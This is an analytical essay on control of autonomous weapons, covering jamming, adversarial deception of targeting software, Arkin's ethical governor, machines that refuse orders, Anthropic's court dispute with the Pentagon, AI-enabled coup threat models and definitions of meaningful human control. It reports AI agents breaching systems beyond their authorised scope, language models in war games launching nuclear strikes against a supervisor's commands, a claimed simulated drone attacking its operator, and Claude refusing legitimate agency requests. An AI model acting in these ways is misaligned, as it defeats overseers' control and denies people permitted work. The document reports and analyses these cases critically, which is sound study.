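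Militaries have strong reasons to choose the second design. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes limited autonomy as a fallback for when electronic warfare breaks direct control. Russia's V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is a response to the jamming of satellite navigation, according to the International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the drone can find and attack targets without a communication link and has hit groups of people at markets. This source is an AI-written entry in an incident database, so it is weak evidence for the market attacks, and it does not establish whether the software picked those people or a person had sent the drone there.

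Operators can also cut the link themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones were cut off this way near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim, and a developer has an interest in making such weapons sound effective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2021 United Nations report on Libya for one of the first documented cases of drones making targeting decisions without direct human control. However, the UN report stated only that the drones could attack without a data link, and left unclear whether any had picked its own target.

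These examples are good evidence that armies are building weapons that cannot receive orders after launch. They are weaker evidence that weapons escape control by accident, because in each case the users seem to have wanted the weapon to operate without further orders.

### Deception

An enemy who knows the features a weapon uses to identify targets can hide them. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how American marines spent a week helping engineers train a robot to detect people. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted across 300 metres of ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, because the engineers had trained it on people walking. The robot was unarmed, but the same gap in a weapon's training would let soldiers get past it.

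The more dangerous trick is to make something harmless look like a target. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT printed a plastic turtle with a pattern on its shell that led image-recognition software to label it a rifle from most angles, though it still looked like a turtle to a person. The researchers had full access to the software. An enemy usually would not, but might get it by capturing a drone with an unencrypted computer. There seems to be no public case of an army using such a trick to turn an autonomous weapon on civilians or on its owners.

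Civilians have also started to use deception. *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a report on the Slovenian news site 24ur, describes people in Zaporizhzhia stretching plastic sheets at a slant over gas tanks so that the software will not recognise the shape. It is unclear whether this works. A drone that fails to find the tank might also target another object nearby.

### Speed and many weapons at once

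A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about fifteen seconds, so the supervisor of a defensive weapon may have no time to notice a mistake, as happened when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A loitering munition may fly for an hour, which gives someone time to correct it, but it may be out of contact with anyone who knows that it needs correcting.

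Weapons systems can also trigger each other. During the Gulf War in 1991, an American frigate's Phalanx gun fired at a cloud of decoy foil that the battleship *Missouri* had released against an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. Both systems worked roughly as their designers intended, and the accident happened because they were used near each other.

Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, fears a "flash crash" on the battlefield, with each side's weapons reacting to the other's faster than any officer can follow. The phrase comes from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent and most of the way back up in little more than half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall. Two armies at war have no shared authority that can pause both sides' weapons.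 Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a smaller version, in which an autonomous patrol on a tense border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

There is no public record of such an exchange between two sides' autonomous weapons, but there is one of weapons on the same side coordinating. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* repeats a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. Nothing in the account suggests that they did anything their operators had not intended. One person could also keep track of three drones, but not of three hundred.

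### Weapons that resist recall

The most famous way an autonomous weapon could escape control is the least well supported. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls it the stop button problem. If engineers train a system by rewarding it for destroying targets, an order to stop reduces its reward, so training might favour behaviour that keeps the order from taking effect. In 2023 an American Air Force colonel seemed to report that a simulated drone had done this by attacking its operator. The story spread around the world before he explained that it had been a "thought experiment" (Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering munitions*).

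Software outside the armed forces has gone beyond its authorised scope. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes breaches by Anthropic's models. None of these systems was a weapon, and no public evidence shows a weapon resisting recall.

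### The soldier and the machine

The table sets an autonomous weapon beside a soldier who has stopped responding, such as the berserk men Shay described.

| | Unresponsive soldier | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Stop orders | May hear the order and keep firing; his comrades may be able to hold him back | Stops if the order reaches it and its designers provided for one |
| Changed facts | No longer tells a farmer from a fighter | Reacts only to changes that its sensor detects and its software covers |
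| Refusal | Could refuse a crime when calm, but probably not in this state | Cannot refuse, apart from limits that people built in |
| Predictability | Poor, though grief and exhaustion give some warning | Good for simple weapons in familiar conditions; poor for machine learning in new ones |
| Numbers | One man, who tires | Every copy of the software can repeat the same error |
| Punishability | A court can try him | A court can try only the people who designed, bought or used it |

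The first two rows show most of what the soldier and the machine have in common. In both cases the commander has started violence that he cannot adjust and that may harm his own troops. An army that would send a berserk gunner to the rear has the same practical reason to worry about an aircraft it cannot call back.

Loss of control is a bigger problem with machines than with soldiers because of scale. An army that loads a faulty target description into a thousand drones repeats the mistake in every one, while one soldier's breakdown is not copied to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points to limits that armies have always had without designing them, since a person can fly only one drone, reacts at human speed and may refuse. Machines also have advantages, because they do not seek revenge for a friend's death and a designer can make them shut down after a set time, such as two hours.

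Autonomous weapons can make it harder to punish those responsible for an attack, but they may also preserve evidence. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* notes that a weapon cannot stand trial, and Mako adds that a drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log to help establish who was responsible. Yet investigators apparently recovered a list of intended targets from the computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreck. They could not have got this from a dead pilot's memory, though the computer did not show who had written the list.

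The comparison fails on obedience, because the aircraft over the valley followed its instructions. Shay's patient had stopped following orders, and at Tarnak Farm Major Schmidt at least heard the controller tell him to hold fire. The aircraft searched the assigned square at the assigned time for the specified shape. It destroyed a villager's empty truck because the commander's instructions had been wrong for half an hour and nobody had sent it a correction.

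This also changes how an army can detect the problem. An officer who doubts a soldier can call him back and see whether he comes. The aircraft would pass the same test whenever the radio worked, even if its software could not tell an ammunition truck from a grain merchant's. Making the aircraft follow its instructions more exactly would not have helped, because it would have hit the same truck. A human patrol out of radio contact also cannot be recalled, but its members can still notice that the men around the truck are now loading sacks of grain.

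## Refusal by machines and by the companies that supply them

A patrol that sees men loading sacks of grain can decide not to fire, but an autonomous aircraft can hold fire only if someone programmed it before launch to do so in such a case.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to do this comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who did the research for the US Army and published it as *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He started partly from the army's 2006 survey of misconduct in Iraq. Arkin thought a robot could do better than the soldiers surveyed because it does not get angry or need to protect itself, so it can wait longer before shooting. He called his safeguard an ethical governor, after the device that closes a steam engine's valve when the engine runs too fast.

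The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. If the aircraft's software proposes to hit the truck, the governor works roughly as follows:

1. It collects evidence from the sensors and the mission data about what the object is, where it is and who is nearby.
2. It checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions that programmers took from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
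3. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule or mission order that requires this attack. If it finds none, it holds fire.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aiming point, and searches for a combination that would destroy the target without exceeding the harm its military importance can justify. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. It gives permission to fire. A human operator can override the answer in either direction, and another part of the system explains the objection to the operator and keeps a record.

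Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone. One scenario came from Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces photographed some 190 Taliban fighters at a funeral and did not bomb them because they were in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor also prevented the drone from firing. This shows that the logic works once someone has marked the cemetery on the map and listed cemeteries as prohibited targets.

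The first step is much harder than the others, because the rules work only if the system has identified the target correctly. The grain merchant's truck would pass every check if the software misidentified it as the ammunition truck. Somebody must also decide before launch how much harm each kind of target can justify, and a commander who wanted the children dead could set that figure high enough for the strike to pass. The governor therefore protects people from errors in the weapon's proposals and from careless operators, but hardly at all from whoever configures it.

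It also does not allow the discretion that Orwell used, since the machine must attack when an order requires it to, unless a rule forbids the attack.

### Machines that refuse orders

Arkin's governor mainly restrains actions the robot itself generates. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), by Grimal and Pollard, British specialists in international law, proposes a machine that can refuse human orders. It would be a future robot capable enough to count, on the face of it, as "conscious".

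Their robot would test each order in stages, with a separate subsystem for each question. It would keep verifying the target and reassessing proportionality throughout the attack. It would also check whether the human had given the order out of revenge or self-preservation. They call this test "robot rules of engagement" and work through its most extreme case, a robot that refuses to launch a nuclear weapon. They add that the duty to take feasible precautions will eventually require commanders to use such machines and respect their refusals.

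Grimal and Pollard would have a robot reject even an order that complies with the law of war if the robot detects human error behind the order. This would give it far more freedom than any army gives a private, since a soldier who refused a lawful order because his commander seemed vengeful would be guilty of disobedience. An angry officer can still give a lawful and sensible order, and the enemy he is angry with may be about to fire.

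They compare the robot to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot raises it too far, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a faulty system of this kind grounded Boeing's 737 Max. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, that system acted on readings from a bad sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. A machine that overrides humans saves lives only when its information is correct, and a stall is far easier to measure than the proportionality of an attack.

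Letting a machine refuse orders weakens its commander's control over it, but forbidding refusal removes a safeguard that soldiers provide. Armies already accept some loss of control from soldiers because the duty to refuse is narrow and a court can review each refusal. But if drones share the same software, one bad rule could make all of them refuse at once.

Software that disobeys its orders may also use more force than they allow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes war games in which language models acted as national decision-makers. In one set, all five models tended to escalate. In another, with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it. These were simulations using models that have since been replaced, and a model in a war game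 may behave differently from one connected to a weapon. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a machine able to disobey will do so by holding fire.

### A weapon that can only abort or ask again

A narrower design avoids that problem by letting the machine depart from its orders only to hold back. It may break off an attack or ask its commander to confirm, but it may never start an unauthorised attack or switch to an unauthorised target. The table compares this design with a weapon that obeys every order and one that can refuse outright. The comparison assumes that the software can detect people, though not always correctly.

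| Situation | Obeys every order | Can abort or ask again | Can refuse outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children the commander has not noticed | Kills them | Asks, and he calls off the attack | Refuses |
| The commander wants the children dead | Kills them | Asks, and he confirms | Refuses |
| It mistakes soldiers for children | Attacks the soldiers | Asks, and loses time | Refuses a lawful order |
| The same mistake, with the radio jammed | Attacks the soldiers | Breaks off | Refuses a lawful order |

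The abort-only weapon works best when the commander is decent but badly informed, which is probably the usual case. It delays his attack by a few seconds, and sometimes he loses the target. Delay is more dangerous in defence, since a ship may be lost if its gun pauses for confirmation before firing at an incoming missile. An enemy who learns what makes the weapon pause can also trigger a pause deliberately, by jamming the radio or putting child-sized dummies on his trucks. The design therefore suits attacks that can wait, such as a strike on a parked truck, much better than it suits missile defence.

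A machine that objects to an order and requires the commander to confirm it does little to stop a criminal commander. Confirmation forces him to give the order knowingly and leaves a record for a court, but he can still give it. An army could require a second officer to agree before anyone overrides the machine's objection, as nuclear forces require two people to launch a missile. That would help, but only because the second officer is a human who can refuse.

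### Anthropic's two limits

A software supplier can refuse before anyone gives an order, by restricting how customers may use its product. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, did this with the Pentagon, and the dispute that followed produced an unusually full public record. Much of that record is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

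American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work permitted some uses that many people would expect such a company to forbid, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

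In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection to the weapons, at least as he put it to the Pentagon, was about Claude's abilities and not a claim that such weapons are always wrong. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

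Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers and would never give any supplier a veto over it. He gave the company three days. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

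Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, no American company had publicly received this designation before under the procurement law, which Congress wrote to protect military systems from foreign sabotage. Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explained that the Pentagon had also designated the company under a different statute, so it had to sue in two courts.

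### The government's reasons

The Pentagon holds that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a company should not add its own rules. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a version of this argument without accusing Anthropic of bad faith. The institute, which filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal case, argues that a supplier who can withhold, alter or put conditions on an important technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

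Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with enemy drones a minute away cannot wait for the company to answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

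The government also feared that the software might fail in the middle of a lawful mission. The Daily Record reports that government lawyers argued Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon unsure what it could use Claude for and risked disabling military systems during operations. A somewhat similar problem had occurred in civilian work in 2025, when Claude refused some legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. But the same failure by software with built-in limits would be much more serious in a battle.

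### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering covert acts, which do not include a company openly insisting on contract terms. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

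The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. In the four-page memorandum that supplied the entire official justification, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures. Michael himself had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

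The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so it does not have to buy Claude. The court did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, when it reviewed the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under that statute or the Constitution. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect of "overly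 constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

The judges had already expressed similar doubts about the model in their questions in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's worry that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Judge Neomi Rao's description of it as a "fundamental black box".

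The designations rest on different laws, so courts can strike down one and uphold the other. But the courts do disagree about whether the government was punishing speech, and about how closely judges should examine a defence secretary's account of a risk. When the Washington court declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

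The majority's worry that a model might stop in mid-operation is reasonable, but that risk comes from limits built into the software. The two limits in dispute were contract clauses, which cannot shut down a model. A model's training might still lead it to decline a lawful request, as happened at the health agency, so the Pentagon would have to test for that even if it got every contract term it wanted. Having to call for permission in real time is a better example of a contractual limit that could endanger troops. An agreement that settled exceptions in advance would remove most of that danger.

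### How a supplier's refusal differs from a soldier's

In the "constitution" it published in January 2026, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, "just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the document does not cover some specialised models, and that Anthropic told *Time* magazine its military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri, a law professor, takes this to mean that the right to refuse is missing where it matters most. Anthropic's wording leaves open how much of the constitution the military models share, but the company has not promised that they will refuse such requests, so outsiders cannot rely on them to do so.

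In this dispute, Anthropic refused through its contract, which ruled out a whole kind of use in advance, including legal uses, without knowing what any commander might need. The gunner beside the truck, by contrast, refuses a particular order because he can see that it is a crime. Anthropic is closer to an arms manufacturer that declines to make a certain weapon. Such a company is unelected, and nobody has a legal duty to obey it. It is also not present at the target, so it cannot notice that the facts have changed.

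Anthropic's refusal threatens command less than a soldier's does, because the Pentagon knew about the company's two limits long before any battle and could buy from another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. A supplier with the best available product can therefore delay a use of AI by refusing, but it will rarely prevent that use for long unless its competitors refuse too.

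Even when a company keeps its limits, they may cover less than the public assumes. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, Claude was reportedly helping to identify targets through Maven, Palantir's military system, despite the president's ban. Neither of Anthropic's two limits prohibited this, since people were still supposed to approve the strikes. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but argues that whether AI should help choose bombing targets ought not to depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He wants legislatures, treaties and other public institutions to decide. But the government is itself a public institution, and in this dispute it demanded fewer limits. Congress could write Anthropic's two prohibitions into law, so that a public institution would have set them, but it could equally allow the Pentagon to do both of the things they forbid.

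### Soldiers as a check on rulers

A ruler who wants to shoot protesters or ignore an election needs people to carry out his orders, and they may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

Two works from 2025 argue that AI could remove this check. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, holds that governments serve their people partly because they need those people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state that could get its revenue and security forces from machines would have less reason to listen to its people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a faster danger, that a small group might seize power if AI systems replaced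 the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires. The danger would be greater if the systems were loyal to one leader or had a hidden loyalty.

Armies have often obeyed orders to use force against protesters, so history supports this argument less than the Moscow example suggests. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army removed him, a court-martial sent him to prison, and his troops went in under other officers and killed people on the way to the square. Egypt's army announced in 2011 that it would not use force against the crowds demanding Hosni Mubarak's removal, but in August 2013 Egyptian police and soldiers cleared a protest camp at Rabaa Square in Cairo, and Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead in a day.

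Rulers also learn which troops to send. Bashar al-Assad lost thousands of soldiers to desertion after 2011, but he relied on units whose officers came largely from his own religious minority, and he stayed in power for thirteen years. His government fell in December 2024, when most of his army would no longer fight for him.

So soldiers do not reliably refuse, and one general's refusal may affect only his own life. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that rulers have to take the possibility of refusal into account. Assad could not send his whole army against the protesters because he did not trust most of it. A ruler with enough obedient machines would not have to choose between units. How much would change depends on how many people the machines still need. A force of piloted drones requires thousands of operators, some of whom might walk out. If a few people control the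 same force through software, the ruler can choose those people for their loyalty.

Disobedience by soldiers can also be dangerous, as when officers overthrow the government they are supposed to obey. A machine that obeyed only lawful authority might protect an elected government better than its generals do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar proposal, in which AI systems would follow the law, refuse to assist a coup and undergo outside checks for hidden loyalties.

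That proposal has the same problem as Arkin's governor, since somebody has to write the rules and keep the power to change them. If the ruler can change them alone, he can remove the machines' ability to refuse whenever it gets in his way. If the supplier can, a company controls the check on the ruler, and Davidson and his co-authors count the heads of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup. Requiring several institutions, such as a court, a legislature and the army, to approve any change would make it harder for one person to remove the safeguard, but mistakes in the rules would also take longer to fix.

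## What "meaningful human control" means

If a machine's safeguards are only as good as the people responsible for them, advocates of human control over weapons must specify what those people need to know and be able to do. Since 2013, the usual name for that standard has been "meaningful human control". Governments and campaigners adopted the phrase quickly but still disagree about what it requires.

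### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in a 2013 paper on British policy. The American writer Thomas Adams had used the same words about robotic warfare more than a decade earlier, but Article 36 turned them into a demand. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) summarize the group's requirements in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the purpose of the mission, why each object was proposed as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 wanted these requirements met for every individual attack, though it accepted that one attack may strike several objects.

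The word "meaningful" excludes human control that is only nominal. If a man in a room fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, a human has fired every shot, but he knows nothing about what he is shooting at or why. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, does not count as control.

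Roff and Moyes, who runs Article 36, think diplomats worry too much about the word "meaningful", which only marks a question for governments to settle. Article 36 would have accepted "appropriate", "significant" or "necessary" instead. The vagueness helped the phrase spread, because states that could not agree where automation ends and autonomy begins could still discuss how much control people should keep. But it also worried Horowitz and Scharre, who warned that the phrase could become "an empty platitude".

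People disagree about how meaningful human control relates to the law of war. Some see it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with the existing law. Others want a separate rule that would make a weapon without meaningful human control illegal even if it complied with all the existing law.

Roff and Moyes give a good reason for an explicit rule. The legal duties of precaution apply to each "attack", and nobody has settled how large an attack can be. If an army could call a week of drone strikes across a province a single attack, one decision by a general at the start of the week would cover every strike.

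### Four accounts of control

Roff and Moyes group the conditions into three periods. Before a war, designers and buyers must make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and the army must train people to use it. During an attack, the commander needs accurate information about the result he wants, the weapon and the place where it will operate. He must act while that information is current, and there must be some way to intervene in time. After an attack that went wrong, identifiable people and the organisations behind them must face consequences.

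The strictest conditions apply to the attack itself. Humans must have control at the tactical level, where somebody decides on a particular attack, so a general's approval of the wider campaign is not enough. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and makes a legal judgement about the new attack. Roff and Moyes do not say how much predictability or information is sufficient, which they regard as a political choice.

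Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons already in use and asked what their users had in common. They arrived at three components:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

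This is deliberately looser than the standard set in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics. ICRAC demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They think a definition is useless if it forbids weapons that armies have long used without controversy. That is a fair objection to requiring "full" awareness, but it also lets existing practice set the standard, and some existing practice may be bad.

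In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is his own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street, yet be unable to because his decision process doesn't respond to that reason. The Delft account applies the same idea to people and machines acting together, using two tests.

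*Tracking* requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. If children were beside the truck, the system would have to register them and change its behaviour, and if they were not, it would have to register their absence. A system that gets the right answer by relying on an irrelevant feature does not meet the condition. The paper describes software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

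The relevant reasons can be those of designers, legislators or anyone else in the chain, not just the operator's. Arkin's ethical governor could therefore pass the test even while blocking its operator's order.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

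Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), a report for ICRAC, give up on finding one standard for every weapon. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
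4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the rule, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people had chosen during planning, or in places such as deserts and the high seas once a human had confirmed that no civilians were there. Level 4 would be allowed only for defensive weapons. Level 5 would be incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the area and time were so tightly limited that a human was in effect choosing the target. Loitering, machine learning and swarming would always count in favour of requiring level 1 or 2, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

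### Four hard cases

The table applies the four accounts to weapons that are hard to classify. Horowitz and Scharre discussed ship defences, and Amoroso and Tamburrini discussed both ship defences and loitering weapons. The other verdicts follow from each account's conditions, and its authors might dispute them.

| Case | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
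|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Fails: nobody judges the attack when it happens | Depends on where it lies and for how long | Fails tracking, passes tracing | Fails: level 5 |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Passes if the crew understands it and can halt it | Passes | Passes where only missiles fly at the ship | Passes as an exception: level 4 |
| Munition loitering over a wide area for hours | Fails: the commander's information goes out of date | Depends on whether everything it might hit there is a lawful target | Depends on what its software can distinguish | Fails unless a human selects the target |
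| Human approves software's target in 20 seconds | Fails if he has only the software's word | Depends on what he knows | May pass if the system tracks well and somebody else understands it | Fails by default: level 3 |

The dispute over the mine is about whether control has to last until the weapon goes off. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, provided the user understands how they will behave. A mine in a fenced and guarded strip that soldiers will clear within a week might meet that condition, but a mine on the path to a well would not. Roff and Moyes want a human judgement about each attack, and a soldier who lays a mine in autumn cannot judge a step that somebody will take the following spring. The mine passes the Delft tracing test, because the soldier who lays it knows exactly what it does. It fails the other Delft test, because its pressure plate responds only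 to weight and a child can set it off as well as a soldier. A device can therefore be simple and predictable, with a clearly responsible owner, and still not be under meaningful human control.

All four accounts can accept the ship's gun, but for different reasons. Horowitz and Scharre almost take its acceptability as given, since at least 30 countries had such defences when they wrote. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it because it only defends. Under Roff and Moyes's account, shooting down several missiles in one engagement could count as one attack, and another system may intervene in time if a human would be too slow. Under the Delft account, the gun's acceptability depends on where the ship is. In empty ocean, speed and direction identify missiles well, so the gun responds to the right thing, but they would be much poorer evidence with friendly aircraft nearby.

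The loitering munition matters most in practice. Suppose one hunts warships over a closed-off stretch of sea. Horowitz and Scharre could accept it, because its user may know enough to be confident that anything it strikes will be a lawful target. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a human to select the ship. They would want the same for the British Brimstone missile when it searches for vehicles inside a box that its operator has drawn. Brimstone cannot loiter, so the operator must already believe there are targets in the box, but he does not choose which vehicle it hits. They contrast this with a salvo fired at a particular line of enemy tanks, where the missiles divide the tanks among themselves but a human has already selected every tank.

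Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't allow the original Brimstone, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person mark the target with a laser. This is good evidence that an air force saw military value in having a person select the target. It doesn't show that the air force thought the older missile was illegal, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law.

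The Delft account is more open to future weapons than Amoroso and Tamburrini's. If software could detect that the enemy had unloaded the ammunition truck, and call off the attack for that reason, it could pass the tracking test with nobody watching, though present software mostly cannot do that.

Twenty seconds can be enough time for meaningful control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds and must rely on sensors, yet Horowitz and Scharre say he is in control because he combines the readings with what he knows about the weapon and the situation. An officer who approves a target that analysts have followed for a month may be in a similar position. If he has only a name and a score, he is much closer to the man watching the light. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that simply requiring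 an operator in the chain is too loose, because he may have too little information and time, and the way the system presents its output may bias him.

The tracing test leaves a loophole here because it requires only one person who understands the software, and that person could be an engineer a thousand miles away. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly close it by giving users a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini's distinction between levels 2 and 3 matters because an officer choosing between two trucks has to compare them, while an officer approving one truck only has to not object.

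Horowitz and Scharre's standard gives the answer "depends" most often, so military lawyers can use it. But it would be weak as a treaty rule, because each state would decide for itself whether its officers knew enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels are easier to apply, but states would first have to agree on the exceptions.

### Control in the whole targeting process

All four accounts pay close attention to whoever launches or approves an attack. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch specialist in military targeting, argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that any analysis of human control should start from how armed forces choose and attack targets in practice. In a planned NATO air strike, a commander sets the aims, staff propose and check targets, specialists match weapons to them, lawyers review the plan and a commander approves it. A pilot then flies the mission, and other people assess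 the damage. The pilot may have had no part in choosing the target and may depend entirely on instruments to find it. Someone who looked only at the cockpit would find very little human control, even if dozens of people had spent weeks on the strike.

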